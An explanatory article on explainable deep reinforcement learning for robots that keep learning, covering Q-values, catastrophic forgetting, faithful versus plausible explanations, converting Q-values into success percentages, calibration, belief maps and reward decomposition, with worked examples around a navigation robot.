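# Explainable AI for robots that keep learning: what explanations of deep reinforcement learning can show users

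## How a learning robot decides, and what a user can ask it

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the actions of reinforcement-learning systems understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic with many thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually. Robots have learned this way to walk, grasp objects and find their way through cluttered rooms, without anyone writing rules for them. Neither the robot's owner nor the engineers who trained it can read the resulting controller. If the robot keeps learning after delivery, the controller also changes while the owner is using it.

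### One decision of a navigation robot

The Unitree Go2 is a four-legged robot about 75 centimetres long. In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer it to a goal without hitting anything. Ten times a second, the network receives the distance and direction of the goal, the robot's recent velocities, and 30 distances from a lidar (a laser scanner), each the distance to the nearest object in one slice of the surroundings. The network then outputs a velocity command, which sets how fast to move forwards, move sideways and turn. The robot's existing controller turns the command into leg movements, which change the next lidar readings.

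The input numbers describe the *state*, the situation the robot is in. They cover only what the sensors pick up, and a lidar cannot detect what is behind a sofa. The output command is the *action*, and the rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. Here the policy is a network with four hidden layers of 128 units. There are about 49,000 weights between those layers alone, none of them labelled with a concept such as "chair" or "too close".

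During training a *reward* follows each action. Qian and colleagues give 10 points for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and at every other step twice the distance by which the robot has come nearer. Grabbing the largest immediate reward would be a poor strategy, because a step towards the goal may also be a step into a dead end. Training therefore aims at the expected discounted reward, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write as

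$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Qian and colleagues set it to 0.99. At ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

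A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the robot's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Suppose a chair stands close to the straight line between the robot and a goal 1.5 metres away. To keep the sums short, each step here covers half a metre, much more than the real robot travels in a tenth of a second. The penalty for a collision is 10 points, as in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a study of lidar robots with nearly the same reward. If the robot goes straight, it earns 1 point on each of the first two steps. On the third, it either reaches the goal (+10, with probability 0.8) or hits the chair (−10, with probability 0.2), for an average of 6 points on that step. If it goes round to the left, it earns nothing for two steps and 1 point on each of the next two, then reaches the goal for certain.

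- Q(straight) = 1 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 6 ≈ 7.87
- Q(left) = 0 + 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.99³ × 1 + 0.99⁴ × 10 ≈ 11.56

So the robot turns left. It would go straight only if the chance of hitting the chair were below about 1.2 per cent. The figure 7.87 does not show the 20 per cent risk. A long, perfectly safe detour could have the same score, so a user who saw the raw Q-values would not know whether the robot was avoiding a crash or just saving time.

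Nobody tells the robot these probabilities. It has to estimate Q-values from experience, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of a standard method, Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. The new evidence is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the difference to correct. If the old estimate for going straight was 9, the step earned 1 point and the best action in the new state is worth 7, or 6.93 after discounting, the bracket is 1 + 6.93 − 9 = −1.07. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops to about 8.89.

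Training adjusts a deep network's weights to move its output in the right direction, since the network has no table entry to overwrite. Velocity commands vary continuously, so the robot cannot score every possible action. Qian and colleagues therefore trained a critic, which learns Q-values, and an actor, which is the policy itself. Training adjusts the actor's weights to favour actions that the critic scores highly. Two million simulated steps took about five minutes. They then froze the policy and tested it on the physical Go2 in a static scene, where it reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for a policy trained in the unmodified simulator.

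### Learning one task after another

A frozen policy suits a robot if conditions stay as they were in training. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, list reasons conditions may change: parts wear, which alters how the robot moves; new obstacles appear; and users come to want something else. *Continual learning* means learning tasks one after another without forgetting how to do earlier ones.

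Neural networks learn new tasks well but tend to forget old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights serve every task, and as Zuffer and colleagues explain, training on a new task changes weights that the old tasks depended on. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, measured this forgetting in a simulated lidar robot that learned four environments in turn, each with more obstacles than the last. With no protection against forgetting, the robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at the second environment just after learning it, 61 per cent after learning the third, and 43 per cent after learning the fourth. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at the fourth environment, so an owner who watched only the newest task would not have noticed the decline.

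There are three usual remedies for forgetting. Replay stores old experience and mixes it into the new training, but this takes a growing amount of storage and sometimes compromises privacy. Weight protection estimates which weights mattered for earlier tasks and, as *SPARS* (2026) describes it, penalises changes to them. Parameter isolation gives each task its own part of the network, often by adding separate modules, so that new learning cannot overwrite old learning.

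With weight protection alone, the success rate of Qin and Zhao's robot in the second environment still fell from 91 to 50 per cent. With their full method, it rose from 88 to 94 per cent. But that method combines replay, weight protection, early imitation of demonstrations and a redesigned critic, and the table of results does not show how much each part contributed.

Forgetting may also depend on what the network learned beforehand. A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that such models show "little to no forgetting" when fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on one task after another. The result puzzled the researchers, because the same plain fine-tuning had usually led to severe forgetting in earlier work. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly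 Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar finding. But a network can keep a skill while the computation behind it changes, so further learning can change the explanation for the same input even when the action stays the same, which is called *explanation drift*.

### What users ask

Most research on explainable robots has concentrated on why-questions. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people video clips and written reports of household robots at work, and asked what questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. Only 9.8 per cent of the 1,893 questions collected were why-questions. People more often wanted to know what exactly the robot had done (21.4 per cent), what else it could do (12.6 per cent) or how well the task had gone (10.7 per cent).

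The participants also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", were rare but scored highest, at 4.01. Why-questions came second from last, at 3.58, though the gap is less than half a point. The participants had watched a robot do a given task only once. Wachowiak and colleagues suspect that people who use the same robot repeatedly would ask different questions, for example about departures from its normal behaviour. Those could well be the main questions for a robot that keeps learning, but the study's data don't show whether they are.

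Methods for explaining learned policies mostly try to answer five questions. A user who asks a factual question, such as how long the cleaning took, needs a good log rather than an explanation of the network.

| The user's question | With the navigation robot | Kinds of explanation that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Why did it turn left? | Saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input said to have mattered; readable steps inside the controller, such as behaviour modes (named numbers like safety against efficiency); the internal features of large robot models |
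| Why not another? | Why didn't it go straight on? | Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ or where the other action would have led; surrogate models, which are simpler, readable copies of the policy |
| What will happen next? | Where will it go after the chair? | Belief maps, which list the future states that the Q-values count on |
| When will it fail? | Will it manage a crowded hallway? | Estimates of the chance of success; surrogate models, which people can check for many states at once |
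| What has changed since last week? | Why does it now avoid the kitchen? | Comparison of explanations from before and after the new learning |

Users can ask a robot about the future, which sets it apart from most other systems that people want explained. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI*, point out that an image classifier treats every picture as a separate case, whereas a robot's present state depends partly on its last action. People who explain someone's behaviour often mention what came before it and what is likely to follow, and a robot's sequence of states and actions at least contains the information for such an explanation.

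The question "Why not another?" is more important than its single row in the table suggests. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviewed work on explanation from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened rather than some alternative Q, called the *foil*. An answer is good or bad only relative to the foil. "Because there was a chair ahead" explains why the robot turned left rather than going straight on, but not why it turned left rather than right, because the chair was an equally good reason for either turn.

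A contrast also makes the choice easier for the robot to explain. The robot can report the biggest difference between the two options, the 20 per cent risk of hitting the chair, without accounting for everything that went into the score of 11.56.

People tend to leave the foil unstated. Only 28 per cent of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected named one. This is consistent with Miller's claim, which covers unstated foils, but it means the robot has to infer the foil, and a robot that can choose any velocity has countless alternatives to consider. Miller suggests looking for what the person would have found normal. He also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil, since some people only want to know how something came about. Among the contrasts they do recognise is one over time, where an object has one property now and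 had another before. "What has changed since last week?" is a question of that type, and its foil is the robot's own earlier behaviour.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from separate software that analyses a finished network not designed to explain itself. A built-in explanation comes from the controller's own structure, for instance when the policy is a short list of rules. Explanations also differ in scope, with some covering one decision and others the policy's overall behaviour. Saulières, in a survey of more than 250 papers, places explanations of a particular sequence of actions between the two. An explanation of one decision can answer a user who asks why the robot turned left just now, but the user can't predict from it when the robot will fail.

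Post-hoc explanations have an obvious weakness. As Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, note, they need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software whose distinction carries over to robots, separate two properties that researchers often run together. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the decision. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, as in this invented case:

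Suppose a robot turns left and the user is told that it did so because a chair blocked the way. In fact, the robot also turns left without the chair, because the free path in its training rooms was always on the left.

Most users would accept the first line, because the chair is there and the turn does avoid it. They might then move the chair, expect the robot to go straight on, and end up standing in its path. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

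Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility. They can't judge whether it is faithful to the network, because anyone who could see that would not need the explanation. Checking faithfulness requires testing the network itself, and one simple test is taking the chair away. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

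Built-in explanations need such tests too. Jacovi and Goldberg call "inherently interpretable" a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns a weight to each word. Some researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

A language model can give plausible answers to all five of the user's questions, in good English, whatever the robot did. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without the robot's logs, or without methods for explaining the robot's decisions, may make up its answers.

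## Telling the user the chance of success

A user learns very little from hearing that turning left has a Q-value of 11.56, because the size of the number depends on how the engineers set the rewards. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) proposed giving the user the chance of success as a percentage instead. In their example, the robot explains a move to the right by giving its 95.8 per cent chance of reaching the table rather than its Q-value of 0.744. If the user asks why it didn't choose another action, the robot can give the percentage for that action too.

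Anyone can check a percentage by counting how often the robot succeeds, but most explanations can't be checked this way. If the robot gives an 80 per cent chance on a hundred occasions, it should succeed on about eighty of them. Whether it does depends on where the percentage comes from. Cruz and colleagues describe three sources: a memory of past attempts, a second set of learned values, and a formula that converts the Q-value.

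### Counting, learning and converting

In the memory version, the robot stores each state it passes through during an attempt, paired with the action it takes there. When the attempt ends, it adds one to the total count for each stored pair and, if it reached the goal, one to that pair's success count. The chance of success is the success count divided by the total count. If the robot has left the first room by the right-hand door 200 times and 150 of those attempts ended at the goal, the chance of success is 75 per cent.

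Cruz gives an example in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* from a simulated grid of twelve squares. The best first move had a Q-value of −0.181, and counting gave it a 73.6 per cent chance of success. However, the stored lists grow with every attempt, and a robot that uses a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it has almost nothing to count.

The learned version keeps a table of success values next to the Q-values and updates both after every step:

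$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\left[\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\right]$$

Here φ is a flag that equals 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the robot takes next. The rule resembles the one for Q-values, but the flag replaces the reward and there is no discount, so a success 200 steps away counts as much as one on the next step. Suppose the table holds 0.60 for the current action and 0.80 for the next one. With a learning rate of 0.3, the current action's entry rises to 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.66. The robot still uses Q-values to choose its actions, so engineers can add rewards that speed up learning without changing what the percentage means. A robot with a camera would need a second neural network in place of the table.

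The conversion needs no extra memory or training. It starts from the assumption that the robot receives a single reward R, on success. If success is n steps away, the Q-value is then roughly R × γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, so one can work backwards from Q to the distance n. Cruz and colleagues rescale this distance into a probability:

$$P = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q}{R}+1\right)$$

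Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The parameter σ is the chance that a move takes the robot somewhere other than intended. When σ is zero, a Q-value equal to R gives 100 per cent, and every tenfold drop in Q lowers the result by 50 percentage points. Cruz and colleagues chose the ½ and the 1 to make the curve resemble those from the other two versions, and neither number follows from probability theory.

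### Six rooms and a sorting arm

They compared the three versions in a simulated house with six rooms. A humanoid robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5 by either of two symmetrical routes. Each of the four rooms in between has an exit from which the robot cannot return. The robot gains 1 point for reaching the table and loses 1 point for leaving through an exit. The results are averages over 20 robots, each trained for 300 attempts with a discount factor of 0.9.

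After 50 attempts, the memory version gave a 70 per cent chance of success for the right-hand door and 48 per cent for the left. The two routes are equally good, and the figures differed only because the robots had explored the right-hand one first. By the end of training the figures were nearly the same. A user who heard the early explanation could easily have concluded that something was wrong with the left-hand route.

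Cruz and colleagues took the memory version as the standard and report mean squared errors below 0.01 for the converted figures. Because the errors are squared, the largest, 0.0095, corresponds to a typical gap of almost 10 percentage points, and the smallest, 0.0045, to nearly 7. The learned table had larger errors, between 0.011 and 0.018. When one move in ten went astray, the table's error for the right-hand door was slightly larger than that of a control made by adding random noise to the memory figures.

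This ranking makes the conversion look better than it is. The memory version averages over all attempts since the start of training, including the less successful early ones, so it lags behind what the robot can do now. A learned table that keeps up with the robot's progress will differ from it for that reason alone. The house is also so small that distance hardly affects the converted figure. When success by the shortest route from room 0 is certain, the Q-value is 0.81, which converts to 95 per cent.

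The three versions' estimates differed most, in relative terms, for moving left in room 1, which takes the robot out of the house and is the action a user would most need to be warned against. The memory version gave a 4.8 per cent chance of success after that move, the learned table 14.6 per cent and the conversion 22.7 per cent.

The 95.8 per cent in the opening example comes from a small test with a physical robot and one user, well before the trial with 228 people that Cruz lists among the later work. The figure doesn't match the formula, which converts a Q-value of 0.744 to 93.6 per cent and would need a Q-value of about 0.824 to give 95.8 per cent. The error is small and does not affect the method.

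A second experiment shows that the choice of R matters far more. Cruz and colleagues trained ten agents to sort six objects onto two tables with a simulated arm, using camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used only the conversion, because counting was impossible and a learned version would have needed another network. Users could then be told that grabbing an object gave the arm a 59 per cent chance of sorting everything, compared with 38 per cent for moving left.

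The arm earns 0.4 points for each of the first five objects and 1 point for the last, 3 points in all. The Q-value for grabbing reached about 0.45, which converts to a 59 per cent chance of success if R is the total of 3. If R is the 1 point for finishing, the same Q-value converts to 83 per cent, and the figure for moving left rises from 38 to 62 per cent. Cruz and colleagues don't compare either set of percentages with how often the arm actually finished. The network's last layer is also a softmax, a function that forces the four outputs to add up to 1. The outputs therefore cannot represent a total reward of 3, and one action's output can rise only if another's falls.

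### Distance mistaken for risk

A few made-up cases show what affects the converted figure. In each, success earns 1 point, failure earns nothing, and every move works as intended, so σ is zero.

| Case | Discount factor | True chance | Q-value | Converted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success, 20 steps away | 0.9 | 100% | 0.122 | 54% |
| Certain success, 20 steps away | 0.99 | 100% | 0.818 | 96% |
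| Certain success, 50 steps away | 0.9 | 100% | 0.005 | 0% |
| Even odds on the next step | any | 50% | 0.5 | 85% |
| One chance in ten on the next step | any | 10% | 0.1 | 50% |

Two robots that behave identically and never fail can thus report 54 and 96 per cent because their engineers chose different discount factors. With a factor of 0.9, each extra step lowers the reported chance of success by about 2.3 percentage points, and a robot 44 or more steps from its goal reports no chance. A 50 per cent chance of success right next to the goal can look much safer than certain success further away. The figure mainly measures distance to the reward, and the logarithm understates the effect of risk.

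The same happens with the navigation robot and the chair. Going straight on had a Q-value of 7.87 and a 20 per cent risk of a collision. With R set to the 10 points for reaching the goal, the conversion gives a 95 per cent chance of success, when the actual chance is 80 per cent. Turning left had a Q-value of 11.56, which converts to more than 100 per cent because the points for moving closer count towards the Q-value but not towards R. The result is then capped at 100 per cent.

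Adjusting σ doesn't fix this. σ is the same in every state, whereas a chair is a hazard in one place, and Cruz and colleagues note that real uncertainty may vary from state to state. Learned Q-values already reflect moves that go astray, so applying σ counts them twice. With σ at 0.1, an action whose Q-value is no higher than R can never score above 90 per cent, even if the robot could try again after a slip.

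A higher Q-value never converts to a lower percentage, so the percentages still show which actions the robot prefers, although several may tie at 0 or 100. An explanation that said only "I rated grabbing above moving left" would therefore be faithful. Giving the rating as a percentage is misleading because users will read it as the chance of success.

The entries in the learned success table can more accurately be called chances. Each one estimates how often the robot reaches the goal after taking an action and then carrying on as it currently behaves, including any random exploration. An entry settles at 1 when success is certain, whether the goal is two steps away or fifty and whatever discount the Q-values use, and hovers around 0.5 when the odds are even. Entries for actions the robot has rarely tried can be unreliable because they may still be close to their arbitrary starting values.

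*Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* (2022) compared the two methods in a simulated car-racing game, using a neural network for the learned version. The learned version gave higher probabilities of success than the conversion, as one would expect if discounting lowers the converted figure. The conversion used slightly fewer computing resources.

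### Negative values and tasks without an end

Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the conversion fails for any action with a negative Q-value, such as the best first move in Cruz's grid. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, therefore rescale the Q-values first:

$$Q_{\text{norm}} = \frac{(Q-Q_{\min})(R-b)}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$$

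Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest Q-values observed for any action in that state, and b is a very small constant. The test used a simulated drone that searches a 40-metre square for a mailbox, moving one metre at a time. Near the bottom-right corner, the trained drone estimated a 97 per cent chance of success for moving left and 88 per cent for moving right. This order makes sense because the mailbox is usually further to the left.

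But the formula then divides the rescaled value by R, so R cancels out almost entirely, leaving the position of one Q-value between the worst and the best seen in the same state. A drone that has learned nothing useful might have Q-values of −50, −60 and −90 in some state. The conversion would give them 100, 94 and 0 per cent, although the drone may never find the mailbox. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can report high chances of success even if it failed to learn its task.

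Tasks without an end have no final reward to use as R, so Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, use the largest reward available in any single step. They trained nine agents on the video game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at a swarm of alien ships. All nine learned to destroy the swarm, yet the chance of success calculated from the Q-values at the starting position was about 68 per cent. That figure fits an R of 30 points, the reward for a ship in the top row. If R were instead the 200 points for a bonus ship that appears at random, the same Q-values would give about 27 per cent.

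The percentages for the six possible actions also ranged only from 67.8 to 68.8, so they barely explain why the agent chose one action over another. Ayala and colleagues suspect that the agent could still complete the task after almost any first move. In the endless version of the mailbox search, where a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one, it is unclear which event's probability the percentage represents.

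### A new reward, an old scale

Further learning can break the conversion even when it worked before. For example, the robot that is certain to succeed in 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9, might move to a task where success earns 10 points instead of 1. Once it has learned the new reward, its Q-value is 1.22 instead of 0.122. If nobody has updated R, the formula gives 104 per cent, which is capped at 100. The stated chance has risen from 54 to 100 per cent, although the robot is only as reliable as before. Every action within 21 steps of the goal now gets 100 per cent, so the robot can no longer use the figure to explain why it prefers one to another.

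Updating R immediately causes the opposite error, making the estimated chance of success temporarily too low. The old Q-value of 0.122 divided by the new R of 10 converts to 4 per cent, and the estimate returns to 54 per cent only as the Q-values grow. In the learned version, the flag is always 0 or 1, so changing the reward doesn't change its scale. The robot still has to make new attempts before the learned values describe the new task.

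### Comparing the stated chance with results

Users need such a percentage to be *calibrated*: when the robot states 80 per cent, it should succeed in 80 per cent of those attempts. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines calibration as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups attempts by stated confidence and averages the gap between the stated and actual success rates across the groups.

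A robot that succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts and always states 70 per cent confidence has no calibration error, but its user can't tell which attempts will fail. Researchers therefore also report how well the confidence separates failures from successes. The usual score is the probability that a randomly chosen failure received a lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average of (c − y)² over all attempts, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

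Recent work on these measures mostly concerns vision-language-action models, many of which learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error. Some of these models choose each movement from a list of options and assign every option a probability. These probabilities measure confidence in the next movement rather than in the success of the task. Zollo and Zemel point out that a model can assign a high probability to its next movement even after a mistake has made success impossible.

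In simulated household tasks, Godwin (2026) found in *CalVLA* that such probabilities separated failures from successes no better than guessing, with a score of 0.45. Training the model on the outcomes of its own attempts raised the score to 0.74 but lowered the success rate from 58 to 55 per cent. A simple readout trained on the unchanged model's internal numbers scored 0.64 without lowering the success rate, and the data were not enough to tell whether the retrained model was really better than this readout. Godwin tested only whether the confidences ranked successes above failures, so a robot that quoted them as percentages could still be far from the true chance of success.

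*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) proved that the predictor with the best possible Brier score at each moment of a task is the policy's undiscounted value function. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this function gives the probability of success, which is what the learned success table estimates. The paper's training method also resembles the table's update rule. It moves each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual outcome.

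On simulated tasks that were not in the predictor's training data, this method improved the Brier score for one large model from 0.172 to 0.097, compared with training every prediction directly on the outcome, but made it slightly worse for another model. On recordings from a physical arm, the score improved from 0.288 to 0.215. Half of those recorded attempts were failures by design, so always predicting 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, only a little worse than the method.

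*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the model's internal state resembles states from successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task, then fits a two-parameter curve to convert this similarity into a percentage chance of success. In simulation, the method had a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.017 for always stating the average success rate. But always stating the average could not distinguish failures from successes, while the method separated them with a score of 0.88.

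They also ran 151 attempts on a physical arm. It put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck into a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. The Brier scores were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always predicting each task's overall success rate would have scored slightly better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, but that requires knowing the rates in advance. For towel folding, the calibration error was 0.158, so the stated chance of success was off by about 16 percentage points on average.

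Researchers disagree about how much these predictors still measure distance from the goal rather than risk of failure. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, argue that value functions trained only on success and failure mostly reflect how far along the task a state appears to be. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, found that in simulation, simple readouts of the models' internal numbers predicted outcomes substantially better than measures of progress or remaining time did. In one task, using such a readout to choose among candidate movements raised the success rate from 26.7 to 44.3 per cent, but they did not see such gains on every task.

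Calibration also has to be redone when conditions change. Huang and colleagues altered the objects, lighting or camera positions in simulated tasks, and refitted the curve for each set of altered tasks on labelled successes and failures from that set before testing. A robot that has just learned a new task in someone's kitchen has few labelled attempts at it, so until it collects more, its stated chances of success depend on a curve fitted to other tasks.

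## Telling the user what the robot expects to happen

A user can learn from a percentage how likely the robot is to reach its goal, but not which way it will go or what it may run into. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that it is impossible in general to work backwards from a Q-value to the events behind it, even though each Q-value sums up a whole expected future. They proposed recording the expected events during training instead.

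### Two paths with the same value

The proof uses a small example in which an agent at a starting point can move to an upper or a lower junction, earning nothing for either move. At each junction, one move earns 2 points and another earns 1, and either move ends the attempt. With no discount, the best total is 2 points by either route, so the Q-values for going up and going down are both 2. The value of being at the start is also 2, and nobody can tell from that number which route the agent will take. If a corridor led to the start, the Q-value for walking along it would also be 2, whichever junction the agent chose afterwards.

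The theorem applies only to tasks with several optimal policies, meaning several equally good ways of acting. Such tasks are common for a navigation robot, which can often pass a chair equally well on either side.

The theorem also applies only to the Q-values themselves. Anyone with a simulator can run the finished policy to see what the robot will do. Yau and colleagues wanted to know which future events had contributed to the Q-values during training, and these can differ from what happens in the simulation.

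### The belief map

Their remedy is the belief map. For every state s and action a, it holds a table H(s, a) of how often the agent can expect to visit each state-action pair from then on, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it also updates the matching table:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right)$$

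Here 1_{s,a} is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. This is the Q-learning rule with a count of visits in place of the reward.

Suppose everything in the small example starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent twice goes up and takes the 2-point move. The first attempt raises the Q-value of the 2-point move to 1 and records half a visit to it. The second attempt raises the Q-value for going up to 0.5. The table for going up then holds 0.75 visits to the move up and 0.25 visits to the 2-point move. Multiplying the visits by their rewards and adding the results gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the Q-value for going up.

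Yau and colleagues call a belief map consistent if this match holds for every state and action:

$$\sum_{x,u} H(s,a)[x,u]\,R(x,u) = Q(s,a)$$

The sum runs over all states x and actions u, and R(x, u) is the reward for taking action u in state x. The proof of consistency is by induction. At the start, all the tables are zero, so both sides of the equation are zero. If the equation holds before an update, multiplying every term of the belief map's update by the rewards turns 1_{s,a} into the reward r and the H tables into the old Q-values. The result is the Q-learning rule, so the equation still holds after the update, and therefore throughout training, even while the Q-values are still wrong.

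The proof requires a fixed reward for each state-action pair. Blackjack doesn't have one, because the result of a hand depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues added four states for results such as winning or going bust.

A belief map needs far more memory than the Q-values. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Yau and colleagues divided the sensor readings into 162 states with two actions each, which gives 324 Q-values but 324 × 324, or about 105,000, entries in the belief map. The Go2 would have about 200 trillion states even if each of its 30 lidar distances had only three levels. Yau and colleagues suggest instead counting visits to a few concepts that people understand. For a household robot, these might include "near the stairs".

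Yau and colleagues also trained a second neural network to estimate the belief map alongside the one that estimates the Q-values. The guarantee doesn't hold for these networks. The first step of its proof fails because both networks start with random weights, so their outputs don't match. The later steps fail because changing a network's weights to correct one entry also changes others. Training moves both networks towards the right values, but their errors need not agree. In a simulated taxi task, the network's comparisons between actions were fuzzier than those from a table, though they showed similar routes. The researchers warn that a wrong map could lead engineers to make harmful changes to an agent that was working properly.

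### What the agent learned and what will happen

Two blackjack agents show how a belief map can differ from a forecast. One was trained well, while the other learned only from a small, fixed collection of stored moves. Both hold cards worth 7 while the dealer shows a 5. Drawing one card is safe, because no single card can take a hand of 7 past 21. But the poorly trained agent's belief map gives too much weight to going bust after a draw, which could only happen through later cards. This agent therefore tends to stop drawing too early. A simulation of the game would not reveal the agent's mistaken expectation, because it uses the real odds.

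An engineer can use the belief map to find the fault, but the map would give users a bad forecast of what will happen next, even though it is faithful to the Q-values.

Subtracting one action's belief map from another's can also show why the agent chose one action over the other. In the taxi task, this revealed two different routes that were equally good, which is the kind of tie the theorem depends on. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

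A robot already in use could start a belief map at zero and update it during further learning. The map would not match the trained Q-values at first, but the two update rules imply that the mismatch would fade if the robot kept learning in all the relevant states. By then, however, the map would describe the later learning and contain no record of the events that shaped the original Q-values.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

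According to Saulières, most methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes report future states or features of those states. Another option is to report the kinds of reward the robot expects. Engineers often build a reward by adding up several types, such as points for progress and penalties for collisions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep a separate Q-value for each type c, so that

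$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

For the navigation robot and the chair, suppose that each step also costs 0.3 points for energy. The Q-values then split as follows:

| Type of reward | Straight on | Left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving closer | 1.99 | 1.95 | −0.04 |
| Reaching the goal | 7.84 | 9.61 | +1.77 |
| Collision | −1.96 | 0 | +1.96 |
| Energy | −0.89 | −1.47 | −0.58 |
| Total | 6.98 | 10.09 | +3.11 |

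The risk of a collision, which cannot be seen in the total of 6.98, now has its own row. The robot could explain that turning left uses more energy but avoids the risk of hitting the chair.

A full list of ten or more types of reward would overwhelm most users, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. They total the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 0.62 points, and add up its advantages, largest first, until the sum exceeds that total. In this example, avoiding a collision is enough on its own. They also report the disadvantages that make those reasons necessary, here the energy.

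The rows follow the engineers' reward formula, so they don't always show how much each cause matters. A robot that hits the chair also fails to reach the goal, so the 20 per cent risk of a collision lowers the collision row by 1.96 points and the goal row by another 1.96. A user who looked only at the collision row would underestimate the effect of the risk.

The parts are correct only if training updates them all using the same next action. After each step, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues finds the action with the highest total in the next state and uses it to update every part. They proved that each part converges to its correct value when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. An earlier method updated each part using the next action that scored highest for that part alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained that way stood directly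 below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. One part included the reward for collecting gold elsewhere and another included the reward for taking the treasure, so the total for walking into the wall counted both. Moving to the treasure scored lower because it would have ended the attempt.

To the engineers' surprise, the split showed that in a simulated Moon landing, the agent's choices even close to the landing pad depended almost entirely on extra rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. The extra rewards were only there to help the agent learn.

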